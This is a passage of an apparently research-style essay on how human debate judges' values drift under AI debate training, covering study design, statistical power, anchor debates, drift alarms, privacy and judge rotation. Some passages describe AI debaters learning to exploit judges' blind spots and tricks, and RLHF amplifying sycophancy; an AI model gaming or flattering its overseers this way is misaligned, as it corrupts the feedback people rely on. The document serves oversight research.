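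Training on the preferences from every round together gave the best results. With human judges, this would also slow the effect of drift, because the early verdicts would stay in the data. In the kidney example, training on all the verdicts so far, in equal monthly batches, gives a ratio of about 2 to 1 after twelve retrainings, compared with 3.8 to 1 with only the latest batch. The eventual ratio is still 4 to 1, because the early verdicts make up a shrinking share of the total. Wolf and colleagues also found it safest to restart the language model from its original version in each round. A developer could restart the debaters too, but the judges would still remember the old debates.

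Freezing the reward model stops further changes in the judges from affecting the reward, but the judges may keep changing if they continue to read debates, for example as auditors.

The debaters also move on to arguments that the early verdicts did not cover, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why collecting more early verdicts would not solve this. A reward model with limited flexibility cannot fit every argument exactly, and the best fit for the debaters' early arguments is generally not the best fit for their later ones. Training may therefore fail to produce the behaviour that people would prefer, even with unlimited early verdicts.

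Any bias in the March verdicts also remains, and training can amplify it, as it can amplify flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* reports computational experiments in which rewards that favoured agreeable replies were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration tested. It proposes subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. A developer could similarly penalise patient stories, but only after recognising that the March judges had overrated them.

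The developer also has to end a freeze to use new verdicts. If it froze the reward model for a year and then trained a new one on verdicts from the same 200 judges, a year of drift would enter the reward at once. The loop would continue, with one round a year instead of twelve.

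## Measuring drift in a pool of judges

Before ending a year-long freeze, the developer in the kidney example would want to know whether the 200 judges have drifted. Existing preference data rarely allow such a check. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that distressing work gradually changes what raters of AI outputs prefer, and predicts that the change grows with exposure. Outsiders can't test this because the available datasets usually leave out what raters had already seen, how long they had been working and when they took breaks.

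Asking judges in December how their views have changed would not work well either. Graham and Coppock (2021) found that people asked this kind of question often report their current attitude, not the change in it. A judge who has always supported payment might therefore say the debates made her more favourable to it. Graham and Coppock greatly reduced this bias by asking people what they would think if they had never heard a piece of information. But a judge would have to imagine a whole year without debates, which is probably harder. The developer therefore needs to start measuring before the first debate.

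### A year-long study

The developer recruits 400 people, so that half of them can serve as a comparison group, and proceeds as follows:

1. Before the first debate, everyone answers a survey of moral and political views twice, two weeks apart. It asks about payment for kidneys and about matters the debates will not cover, such as paying poor people to join risky drug trials.
2. A random draw sends 200 people to the kidney debates. The comparison group judges debates about reading comprehension.
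3. All the kidney judges start with the same four archived debates, which will serve as anchor debates.
4. A second draw gives half of each group one debate a week and the other half one a month.
5. Every three months, everyone repeats the survey a week after their latest debate. Each kidney judge also gets a debate with a known answer and sees one of the anchor debates again, unannounced. The order of the anchor debates varies from judge to judge.
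6. Everyone answers the survey twice in the last month of judging and once more three months after it ends, including people who left early.

The last survey shows whether a change lasts after the debates end. In the model of weekly debates, the temporary part of a judge's shift would have almost entirely faded by then, leaving the permanent part.

Each part of the study tests a different rival explanation for a change in verdicts or survey answers.

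| Rival explanation | What tests it | Sign that the rival is right |
|---|---|---|
| News events | Comparison group | Both groups' views change equally |
| Fatigue | Surveys a week after a debate | The change disappears with rest |
| Dropout | Baseline answers of everyone who started | The average changes, but individuals' answers do not |
| Growing skill | Debates with known answers | Accuracy improves, but answers about values stay the same |
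| Changed use of the rating scale | Choices between concrete cases | Ratings change, but choices do not |
| Better debaters | Anchor debates | Verdicts change on new debates but not on old ones |

How much the comparison group matters depends on how people form opinions. *Measuring change and stability in personal culture using panel data* describes several rival accounts. In one, people construct their answers on the spot from what opinion leaders are saying. In another, they hold real opinions but revise them when they get new information. In a third, their views are settled, and public opinion changes only as one generation replaces another. Under the first two accounts, a patients' campaign in the news could change the judges' answers within months, and only a comparison group would reveal that the campaign, rather than the judging, had caused the change.

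The second draw assigns judges to weekly or monthly debates, to show whether more exposure causes more change. If judges chose their own workload, those who already cared most about patients might take the most kidney debates, and the debates would appear to have caused views the judges held beforehand.

People can both improve and tire within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses data from 2,571 people who each labelled 200 images in sequence. Their average accuracy was 94.9%, but one of them improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then got worse in the second half and partly recovered. Anchor debates should therefore come at random points in a judge's shift. The debate before an anchor may also affect its score, since a mediocre case for payment might look better after a terrible one. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch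 Model* (2026) presents a statistical model of scoring in which the quality of one piece of work can affect how severely a rater scores the next.

Dropout can undo the benefit of random assignment. If opponents of payment leave the kidney group in frustration while similar people stay in the comparison group, the two groups are no longer alike. The developer should therefore pay dropouts to complete the later surveys and count them in their original group.

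### What 200 judges can reveal

The number of people the study needs depends on d, the difference between the groups' average views divided by the standard deviation of those views. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 16/d² people, which is 400 people for a d of 0.2. The 16 is rounded from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². A result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and 80% of results pass that limit when the true difference is 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The 2 is there because both averages contain error.

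A baseline survey roughly halves the 400 people needed per group. If people's answers before and after the debates correlate at 0.7, the baseline accounts for 0.7², or 49%, of the variation in the final answers. Only the remaining 51% obscures the effect of the debates, so 400 × 0.51 = 204 people per group are enough. Surveying everyone twice before and twice after reduces the noise further. If any two surveys correlate at 0.7, a similar calculation gives 109 people per group.

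The table gives the smallest difference, in standard deviations, that the study would detect 80% of the time.

| Comparison | One final survey | One survey before, one after | Two before, two after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kidney judges and 200 others | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 100 weekly and 100 monthly judges | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Suppose views on payment have a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale, and each debate pushes a judge 3 points towards payment, as in the model of weekly debates. A week after a debate, weekly judges would be 11.6 points from where they started and monthly judges 4.0. The average shift across both groups would be 7.8 points, or 0.26 standard deviations, which the study would detect against the comparison group. The gap between weekly and monthly judges is about the same size, but detecting it reliably would take two surveys at the start and two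 at the end. If the less exposed half judged every fortnight instead, the gap would be only about 5 points, and the study could easily miss it. Having half the judges work monthly rather than weekly would reduce the pool's output from 200 verdicts a week to about 125.

A pool of 200 is too small to answer several other questions. If the debates favoured one side only slightly and moved judges by 3 points (0.1 standard deviations), the study would need 816 people per group to detect the shift, even with a baseline survey. It would need about as many to show that one half of the pool, such as the younger judges, had drifted 0.2 standard deviations more than the other half.

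It also provides little information about any one judge. With a correlation of 0.7 between surveys, a judge's answer on payment would have to move about 46 points to stand out from ordinary variation, and about 10 of the 200 judges would move that far by chance. The developer could conclude that debates had changed the group without being able to identify any judge who had drifted.

These calculations assume that people respond independently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that raters who share working conditions may shift together, so they multiply the required number of people by a standard correction factor, 1 + (n − 1) × ρ, where n is the size of a team and ρ is the correlation between teammates. If the developer assigned whole teams of 10 to the same group and ρ were 0.05, the factor would be 1.45, and the required number would rise from 204 to 296.

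Assigning individuals avoids most of that drawback, but teammates in different groups may then influence each other. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) tried to compare raters who received feedback on their drift with raters in a control condition. The comparison failed, apparently because of contamination through the team leaders who passed on the feedback.

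### Anchor debates and models of rater drift

Exam scoring already uses a method similar to anchor debates. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs the US national school tests, has raters rescore some answers from earlier years. According to NCES's *t statistics*, supervisors divide the average change in score by its standard error to get t, and scoring stops if t is below −1.5 or above 1.5.

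For an anchor debate, a switch towards payment could count as +1, a switch away as −1 and an unchanged verdict as 0. Suppose that in September, 24 of the 200 kidney judges switch towards payment and 10 switch away. The average change is 0.07, with a standard error of about 0.029, so t is 2.4. The total share who switched, 17%, is within the range Keswani and colleagues found when people simply answered the same question again, so only the imbalance between the two directions suggests drift.

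*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two preference datasets and found that the typical annotator treated similar prompts inconsistently, so removing a few careless judges would not eliminate the ordinary switching.

The developer also needs many repeated verdicts to tell whether a judge's standard has shifted. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of antithesis in research papers, with 80 hidden repeats each. The first gave the same label to 61 of the repeats, and the second to 67. The second annotator found more examples annoying in a second batch, labelled on a different day, with the share for recent papers rising from 5.6% to 10.0%. But only two of that annotator's repeats changed to "annoying" and none changed the other way, which is too few to tell whether the standard had shifted.

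Choosing anchor debates by their original verdicts can make a judge seem to drift when she hasn't. Suppose a judge reverses one verdict in ten at random, and the developer shows her 80 debates she had decided for payment and 20 she had decided against. She will reverse about 8 of the verdicts for payment and 2 of those against, so she will seem to have moved against payment. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, show that this kind of selection can also hide real drift. To correct for it, they compare later reversals with reversals from the original scoring period, separately for each original score. In simulations covering 78,750 combinations of conditions, only this corrected analysis was effective. The developer should therefore repeat some anchor debates within the first month, to learn how often judges reverse themselves before much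 drift could have occurred.

Anchor debates have two other weaknesses. First, the debaters will have improved by September, so a debate from March may stand out as old. Mixing in other debates by older versions of the debaters would make the anchors harder to spot. Second, a judge may read an old debate differently because she has since learned facts that neither side mentioned. A changed verdict on an anchor debate is evidence that the judge has changed, but the survey is needed to help show whether her values changed.

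Rater-drift models combine verdicts from many judges and debates. Most are versions of the many-facet Rasch model, which separates the quality of the work from the severity of the rater. A version for debates might be:

log-odds of a vote for payment = strength of the case for payment in this debate + this judge's leaning this month

If the strength is 0.5 and the judge's leaning is 0, she has a 62% chance of voting for payment. If her leaning rises to 0.5, the chance is 73%.

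Such a model can correct for changes in who is judging. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI system that interviews job applicants. Over five months, human reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and when the stricter one joined, the system's raw scores stopped rising. After correcting for differences between reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the system had improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the five months.

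The correction assumes that each reviewer's severity stays constant. If both had become more lenient at the same rate, the interviewing system would have seemed to improve. In the debate version, adding 0.5 to every judge's leaning and subtracting 0.5 from every debate's strength leaves the predicted verdicts unchanged. Anchor debates resolve this ambiguity because their strength does not change.

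The models are less reliable at detecting gradual changes. In *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, Wolfe, Moulder and Myford tested one on simulated raters. It detected practice and fatigue effects more than half the time only when they were very large, though it rarely flagged a stable rater.

Real raters drift, but the effect on results can be small. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) analysed scores from a 2002 English literature exam. Some raters' accuracy changed as scoring went on, while others changed how they used the scale. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises research by the company's own staff on three yearly rounds of school tests. Drift changed students' results by less than one point on tests with ranges of 432 to 582 points.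 This is good evidence that a large scoring operation can stay stable, but its raters scored against expert benchmarks, which kidney judges don't have.

### Whether the survey keeps its meaning

Survey answers are comparable over time only if people with the same views give the same answers in March and September, a condition statisticians call measurement invariance. Suppose a judge rates the pressure on a typical poor seller at 6 out of 7 in March. After fifty debates about desperate people, she saves 6 and 7 for the worst cases and gives the typical seller a 5, though she may be just as worried about sellers as before.

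The usual check is to ask several questions about each value and see whether the answers keep the same relationship to one another. If only the answers to the question about pressure shift, the meaning of that question has probably changed. If the answers to every question about protecting the poor shift in proportion, a change in values is more likely. Exact invariance is rare, so some methods allow small departures. *Approximate measurement invariance in cross-classified rater-mediated assessments* applies one such method to observers' scores of mathematics lessons, but cautions that the correct model for real data like these is unknown.

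Choices between concrete cases provide a second check, because they don't involve a rating scale. The survey could describe payment schemes that vary in their gains for patients and the number of sellers under pressure, and ask which ones each judge would accept. In the simple model of the kidney verdict, a judge who gives welfare a weight of 0.4 accepts a scheme once its gain exceeds 1.5 times the pressure. At a weight of 0.5, she accepts it once the gain exceeds the pressure. If her ratings change but this threshold does not, she is probably just using the scale differently.

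Answering surveys can change people's later answers, an effect called panel conditioning. *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys* (Warren and Halpern-Manners, 2012) argues that social scientists should worry about it more than they do. A judge who has to state her view on kidneys every three months may think about the subject more than she otherwise would and settle on a firmer opinion.

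The evidence from survey panels is mostly reassuring. Pew Research Center found no sign that repeated interviews had biased its panel's answers about party preference or voting, although joining the panel slightly increased voter registration. *Panel conditioning in difficult attitudinal questions* reports that new respondents say "don't know" more often than experienced ones, but that the two groups' measured preferences do not differ systematically. In Australia, *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes* found that answers became more valid for two of five attitudes and less valid for one, with no change for the other two.

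Conditioning that affects both groups equally cancels out when the groups are compared. The developer could measure it by letting a random half of the comparison group skip every survey between the baseline and the end. A harder problem is that surveys might make kidney judges pay more attention to the debates, which would affect only their group. Giving some kidney judges fewer surveys would test this, but the groups would become small.

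Memory could hide drift, because a judge who remembers choosing 6 may choose it again to seem consistent. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, found that some members of a German panel remembered their answers from the previous survey. Rotating between equivalent questions should help. Judges also see each anchor debate only twice, at least two months apart, which limits the same problem there.

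### Tracking disagreement

Judges can become more alike while their average stays the same. The exam raters whom Hoskens and Wilson studied drifted towards the mean. The developer should therefore also compare the spread of survey answers in the two groups.

The share of judge pairs who disagree about an anchor debate is a simple measure for verdicts. If a share p of the pool votes for payment, two randomly chosen judges disagree with a probability of about 2 × p × (1 − p). If support rises from 60% to 75%, this probability falls from 48% to 37.5%. Better debaters cannot explain the fall, since the debate is the same both times.

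Changes in spread are harder to detect than changes in the average. With 200 people in each group and roughly bell-shaped answers, the standard deviation among kidney judges would have to fall by almost a fifth for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The study would also fail to detect drift in random directions. In the model of weekly debates, such drift has a standard deviation of 4.9 points among judges. Ordinary variation between two surveys has a standard deviation of about 23.2 points, and the drift would raise this only to 23.8.

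### Raising an alarm

NCES estimates that its limit of 1.5 wrongly rejects about 15% of acceptable differences when raters rescore many answers. A separate test every month with that limit would therefore produce a false alarm about every seven months. It might also miss a small, steady drift that never crosses the limit in any one month.

The developer could track drift with a cumulative sum chart, which factories have long used to catch small, persistent changes. Surveying a different third of each group every month would give monthly readings without surveying any judge more often. Each reading is the difference between the kidney judges and the comparison group, in standard errors. The developer adds each reading to a running total, subtracts an allowance of 0.5, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. An alarm sounds when the total passes 4. The developer keeps a second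 total to detect movement in the opposite direction.

Suppose the readings are 0.9, 1.2, 0.7, 1.4, 1.1, 0.8, 1.3 and 1.0. None is outside the NCES limit, but the running total reaches 4.4 in the eighth month. If the readings are independent, these settings give a false alarm about once every 168 months and take an average of 8.4 months to detect a steady shift of one standard error. Detecting the same shift by waiting for a single reading of 3 standard errors would take about 44 months on average.

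The readings would not be fully independent, because the same people return every three months. If the kidney judges happened to favour payment slightly more at the start, part of that difference would recur in later readings and build up in the total. Because the kidney judges are drawn at random, the developer can correct for this by having a computer shuffle who counts as a kidney judge thousands of times and recalculate the chart each time. The developer then sets the limit based on how high the total climbs by chance.

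Zhang and Esposito offer a rule for how often to measure. When sampling error is small, the best interval between measurements is √(2c / (κ × q)), where c is the cost of a round of measurement, κ is the cost of acting on an inaccurate estimate and q is the variance of the weekly change in what is being measured. If q is four times as large, the best interval is half as long. Nobody knows q for debate judges, so it makes sense to measure often at first and less often if little changes.

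When an alarm goes off, the developer should first stop feeding new verdicts to the reward model, which disrupts little and is easy to reverse. The developer can then look for ordinary causes, such as new instructions, a change in pay or a software update that put one side's argument first. If those don't explain the change, the developer should then check whether it has spread to questions the debates did not cover, and ask judges for their reasons. Estimates of feedback strength from successive reward models can help show whether the loop is amplifying the change. If the pool has drifted, the developer may need to replace some judges.

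The usual responses to drift in exam scoring do not suit judges of moral questions. After an alarm, NCES raters usually discuss answers with their trainer or repeat their training. *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems* adds that exam organisations may change students' scores or end a rater's employment. Retraining works for exams because raters can return to an agreed standard. Training kidney judges to reproduce their March verdicts would mean treating those verdicts as correct, and dismissing judges whose views had changed would teach the others to hide changes in their own views.

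### Hidden views, privacy and the meaning of a change

Judges may hide their views even without such a threat. Someone who opposes organ sales on religious grounds may not want her employer to know. Concealment that stays the same all year does little harm, since it affects the first and last surveys alike, but a judge could become more guarded as she learns which answers seem welcome. Burgard, Bosnjak and Wedderhoff reviewed studies of repeated surveys on sensitive subjects and describe evidence that the effects of repetition depend on the type of question, so the developer can't assume that concealment will stay constant or fade.

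One way to protect judges' privacy is to add randomness to their answers. Each judge privately flips a coin before answering whether she supports payment. She says yes if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 80% say yes, the estimated share who support payment is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 60%, but no single yes reveals anyone's opinion. The method would need about 2.7 times as many people for the same precision and would lose much of the benefit of comparing each person with her own baseline.

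Employers' records of workers' political opinions are also a legal problem. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse a request from their employer. Another exception covers scientific research and statistics, if EU or national law provides for it and requires suitable safeguards. Article 9 still applies when names are replaced with codes if the developer can link the codes to people.

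To protect judges' privacy, a university or another outside body could run the survey, keep the individual answers and give the developer only results for large groups. Judges should be able to decline the survey without losing work. The developer would still have each judge's verdicts, and two years of verdicts on organ sales, abortion or immigration could reveal as much as a questionnaire, so the same outside body could also hold the link between verdicts and names.

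A further objection is that the developer cannot tell learning from corruption by measurement alone. Suppose the kidney judges end the year 8 points more favourable to payment than the comparison group, and three months later they are still 5 points more favourable and also more willing to allow paid drug trials. The survey figures would be the same whether the judges had come to appreciate the suffering of patients on the waiting list or had read too many vivid stories. The tests for telling learning from drift, such as varying which side has the more skilled debater, can help somewhat, but without the measurements the developer would not know there was a change to examine.

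## Replacing long-serving judges with fresh ones

If the judges' values have drifted, the developer can bring in new judges who have read none of its debates. It can also do this routinely from the start, so that long-serving judges never give all the verdicts.

### How rotation weakens the loop

In Hardt's retraining rule, the verdicts of long-serving judges have the average value s + β × m, where m is the current model. Fresh judges have not responded to any earlier model, so their verdicts average s. If they supply a share φ of all verdicts, the new average is:

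φ × s + (1 − φ) × (s + β × m) = s + (1 − φ) × β × m

Using fresh judges for a share φ of the verdicts reduces the feedback strength from β to (1 − φ)β and leaves the stable signal s unchanged. In the kidney example, s is 1 for both considerations, and β is 0.8 for welfare and 0.2 for protection. If fresh judges give a fifth of the verdicts, the feedback strength for welfare falls to 0.64. With no penalty on large values, the weight on welfare then settles at 1 / (1 − 0.64), or about 2.78, instead of 5.

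| Share of fresh verdicts | Welfare | Protection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 1.25 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 3.57 | 1.22 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 2.78 | 1.19 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 1.11 | 1.5 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The first few recruits make the most difference. Without them, the ratio of the weights eventually passes 3, and the reward model starts to give a higher score to the payment scheme that raises welfare slightly but puts heavy pressure on sellers. If just over 9% of verdicts came from new recruits, the ratio would stay below 3 and this reversal would not happen.

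The weight of fresh judges' verdicts in training matters more than the number of fresh judges. If 20 of a week's 200 verdicts come from fresh judges and the developer counts each of them 2.25 times, they make up 20% of the total weight. The result is as precise as 180 equally weighted verdicts, which is only slightly less precise than 200. Giving those 20 verdicts half the total weight would reduce the precision to that of 72 verdicts.

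The formula somewhat overstates the benefit of rotation, because even a fresh judge votes after reading a debate by the current model. In the model of weekly debates, one debate moves a judge about a fifth as far as a year of debates does. If the feedback from fresh judges is also a fifth of the usual strength, taking 20% of verdicts from them gives a ratio of about 2.5 instead of 2.3. A pool of only fresh judges would still settle at a ratio of about 1.1.

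The bigger difficulty is that a judge is fresh for only one debate. Getting 40 of the 200 weekly verdicts from people who have never judged before would take 2,080 recruits a year. Most practical designs therefore limit judges' exposure rather than eliminate it.

### Terms, rests and reserves

The simplest design is a fixed term. The table shows the average shift, right after a debate, in a pool of 200 judges who leave at different times. It uses the model of weekly debates, with a push of 3 points per debate. The first set of figures assumes that every shift eventually fades, and the second assumes that a tenth of each shift is permanent.

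| Term | Recruits per year | Average shift, all fades | Average shift, a tenth permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One debate | 10,400 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 weeks | 2,600 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| 13 weeks | 800 | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| 26 weeks | 400 | 12.5 | 15.3 |
| 1 year | 200 | 13.6 | 20.2 |
| 2 years | 100 | 14.1 | 28.4 |

If all shifts fade, terms of moderate length do little to reduce the drift. A judge drifts most of the way to the ceiling in three months, so the developer would need terms of about a month to halve the drift. If a tenth of each shift is permanent, cutting the term from two years to six months nearly halves the drift and takes only 300 more recruits a year. The survey three months after judging ends would help the developer decide how long terms should be.

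Replacing all 200 judges on the same day would give the same average over a year, but the reward would jump each time. Staggered replacement avoids the jumps and lets the developer compare newcomers' and veterans' verdicts on the same debates every week. The developer should keep the two groups from discussing those debates, or the veterans may pass on their views.

Rest periods would let the developer keep experienced judges instead of continually training new ones. If judges worked one month in three, their shift would peak at 9.4 points instead of 14.6, since only 16% of a shift remains after two months away. The developer would need 600 judges to fill 200 places, and rest would not reverse the permanent part of a shift.

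Limiting how many debates each judge reads on a topic may cost even less, because the developer doesn't have to recruit anyone. Suppose the developer has 13 recurring questions, each with 200 judges. If all 2,600 judges rotate through the questions, each judge reads about kidneys only four times a year. The effect of one kidney debate on a judge's opinion of payment would almost disappear before her next one, but the general weight she gives to welfare would be less protected.

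The developer could also keep a reserve panel whose verdicts never enter training. Each member would judge one current debate, and the developer would compare the panel's verdicts with the pool's. If 75% of the pool and 60% of the reserve side with payment, the gap is about 2 standard errors with 50 people in the reserve and 3.2 with 200. This directly estimates the stable signal, but it doesn't weaken the feedback unless the developer acts on the result.

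### What experience adds

The most detailed evidence on judges' skill comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Nineteen people at New York University, most of them from its debate team, took turns as debaters and judges between February and August 2023. The debaters argued about science fiction stories that the judge could not read, and they could quote only short passages.

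Judges picked the right answer in 84% of these debates. The better half were right at least 90% of the time, and the top two made no mistakes in 36 debates. Some of this spread is luck. The study's statistical model, which separates luck from skill, implies that a judge one standard deviation above average would be right about 90% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation below average about 79%.

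Those are differences between people, and practice may explain only some of them. Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer after every debate and held regular meetings to discuss mistakes, which should have helped them learn. But their main results compare types of session, not each judge's early and later debates. Sessions with a single human adviser began only in June, when many judges had months of practice with debates. Accuracy in those sessions was only 74%, so practice with debates evidently did not make judging a single adviser easy.

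Recruits could learn some of the necessary skill in minutes. In a third of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had stopped the debate after one round or immediately after changing her mind, so neither debater could answer her final reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in such cases. If that had corrected all of these mistakes, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. Overlooking a clear argument contributed to 38% of the mistakes and is harder to prevent with a rule.

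A second debater who argues the other side also seems to make up for some weakness in the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates, compared with 22% of sessions with a single adviser, and they differed less from one another in debates. Most errors in debates came from the honest debater's poor choice of quotations. A judge's inexperience may therefore matter less in debate training than in ordinary human feedback.

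Newer studies mostly use people who judge a single debate, so they show how well beginners judge but not how much they would improve with practice. The beginners studied by Carro and colleagues in 2026 did far worse than the New York judges. But they also had harder subjects, no source text behind the debaters' quotations and no chance to question the debaters, so experience may explain little of the gap. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, participants who based their verdict on physical evidence named the real culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Telling new judges to look for such evidence might help, although the people who mentioned it may simply have been more careful readers. No one appears to have randomly assigned some debate judges more practice than others.

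Beginners' mistakes do less damage if they are random. Buhl and Pfau argue that random errors should average out over training, so only systematic ones are a concern. Suppose recruits misread one debate in ten and vote for the side they would otherwise have rejected. If 70% would have sided with payment, 66% now do. The reward is slightly weaker but still favours the same side. Drift in long-serving judges can move everyone's verdicts in one direction, and collecting more verdicts would not correct that.

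New judges make some systematic errors, which the debaters would learn to exploit. A judge who has seen fifty debates may have learned to discount length and jargon. If every judge is in her first week, those tricks keep working, and training leads the debaters to use them more often. Rotation would then remove judges whose values have shifted, but their replacements would be easier to fool.

The developer can avoid much of this by training recruits on other material. A fresh judge is new only to this training run, so she could practise on archived debates between people, about stories with known answers, and learn to spot tricks before she reads anything about kidneys. This practice takes time and may not prepare her for techniques the current debaters have just discovered. Mixing veterans and beginners makes it harder for one trick to work on everyone.

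### What recruits bring and veterans take away

Recruits may also have talked for years with public AI systems, some of which may be earlier versions of the model in training. If that model tells the public that paying donors would save lives, the recruits' views will partly follow it, and s is no longer independent of the model. Comparing recruits with veterans would not reveal this influence, because both groups have had it. The developer could compare each intake's first survey with those of earlier intakes, but the news could also cause a change. Hiring only people who avoid AI would produce an unrepresentative sample of the public.

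A deeper objection is that recruits' values are only a reference point. According to the formula, rotation removes the same share of everything judges pick up from the model, including what they have rightly learned. After a year of debates, a judge may have realized that a poor seller can consent freely and still have had no decent alternative. If the developer replaces her with somebody who has never thought about it, the reward no longer reflects that insight.

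Judging skills can disappear in the same way. Michael and colleagues' judges developed a strong norm of heavily punishing obvious lies, although nobody had told them to. Judges who are replaced often might never develop such a norm. The developer could write it into the instructions, but it would be harder to write down a feel for when an argument is too neat.

To preserve some of the moral learning, departing judges could write down what changed their minds, and other people could write replies. Some fresh judges would then read both and take a week to think. If their views shift the same way without fifty vivid debates, it is more likely that the arguments themselves persuaded the veterans. The developer would need to keep this group separate from the replacement judges, because its members would no longer be fresh. If the group isn't persuaded, the veterans may still have learned something,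 since some moral insights may require long familiarity with a subject.

### Surveys, juries and constitutional courts

National surveys have used staggered replacement for decades. The Current Population Survey, which produces the US unemployment rate, interviews a household for four months, leaves it alone for eight, then interviews it for four more. An eighth of the households are new each month. Each group of households that started in the same month should represent the whole country, so all the groups should give the same unemployment rate.

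Survey results can differ depending on how many times people have already been interviewed, which statisticians call rotation-group bias. In *The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias* (2017), the economists Alan Krueger, Alexandre Mas and Xiaotong Niu found that this gap had grown considerably in the US Current Population Survey. In the first half of 2014, unemployment was 7.5% among people in their first month of interviews and 6.1% among those in their last. They attribute the growth partly to people dropping out, because the gap had grown much less among households that completed all eight interviews. They found no such bias in Canada's survey, so repeated interviewing does not always cause it.

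Staggering revealed the problem, but it did not show whether newcomers or veterans answered more accurately. The survey uses answers from both. Keeping most households from one month to the next also makes changes in unemployment easier to measure, because the same people answer twice. Similarly, a debate developer who used only new judges would have a pool less affected by past debates but would get noisier estimates of change.

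Juries go much further towards independence, since many American courts dismiss jurors after one trial. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked trial judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal cases that went to juries. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of cases. The jury was more lenient in 19%, and the judge in 3%. Inexperienced people thus usually reached the same verdict as the professional, and were more lenient in most of the cases where they disagreed.

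Experience is only one possible reason for that difference, since judges also have legal training and sometimes know of evidence that the jury never hears. Comparing jurors with one another tests the effect of experience more directly. In *Juror Experience and Jury Verdicts* (1985), Ronald Dillehay and Michael Nietzel found that juries in a Kentucky court convicted modestly more often when more of their members had sat on earlier trials. The court did not randomly assign experienced jurors to trials, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

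In court, a professional judge makes up for jurors' inexperience by explaining the law and excluding improper evidence, while the jurors decide the facts. Debate training could copy this by having a long-serving moderator check quotations and point out unanswered arguments before a fresh judge votes. The moderator's drift could still influence which arguments she points out, but it would no longer affect the verdicts directly. Trials also show how a repeat player can exploit beginners, because a lawyer can use the same trick on every new jury.

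At the other extreme, term limits for judges can allow many years of service. Members of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court serve for up to twelve years and cannot serve again. Reformers in the United States have proposed staggered eighteen-year terms for Supreme Court justices. Limits this long preserve expertise, but they would come too late for justices who drift in their first couple of years on the Court, as Earl Warren did.

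The ban on reappointment may be the more useful lesson, since a judge who cannot serve again has little reason to please whoever appoints judges. Debate judges whose contracts depend on agreeing with the majority would have a reason to conform, even if the developer replaced them often. A fixed term that their verdicts could not shorten or extend would remove that reason.

### Panels of diverse judges

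A developer could have several people judge each debate instead of changing the judges over time. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), argues that debaters can steer a debate towards a judge's blind spots whenever her errors are systematic, and proposes a jury as a partial remedy. One person's blind spot matters less in a jury, provided that the jurors' errors are fairly uncorrelated. If the jurors share a bias, combining their votes can amplify it.

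Majority voting causes the amplification. Suppose a story about a patient gives each juror a 60% chance of siding with payment on a question where they would otherwise be split evenly. A panel of three independent jurors deciding by majority will then side with payment 65% of the time, and a panel of seven will do so 71% of the time. If the reward is instead the share of jurors on each side, the reward for the payment side averages 60%. A developer who uses panels for questions about values should therefore base the reward on the share of jurors.

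Correlation between judges' errors also limits how much a larger panel helps. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, applies the correction factor for teams of raters to panels. The factor is 1 + (n − 1) × ρ, where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With 200 judges and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is about 11, so the panel is as informative as about 18 independent judges.

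Human panels have shown some promise on factual questions. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, weighting votes by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while discussion after the debate added nothing. But a diverse panel protects against drift only if its members drift differently. If a year of debates moves every member 12 points towards payment, the panel's average also moves 12 points. Diversity and rotation therefore address different problems, and a developer can recruit for both. A diverse intake also matters because, in the study by Rahman and colleagues, having an opponent in the debate protected judges with mainstream views more than sceptical ones.

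Changing the debate protocol may also help. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* discusses strengthening the protocol to partly compensate for systematic human error, for example by choosing when to consult people and how to train the judges.

### Frozen reward models and AI judges

A frozen reward model prevents drift more completely than rotating judges does, and it costs much less. But the best reason to pay for fresh judges is that they can read September's arguments without having been influenced by the summer's debates. They also bring in changes in public opinion since March, which could make their judgments better or worse.

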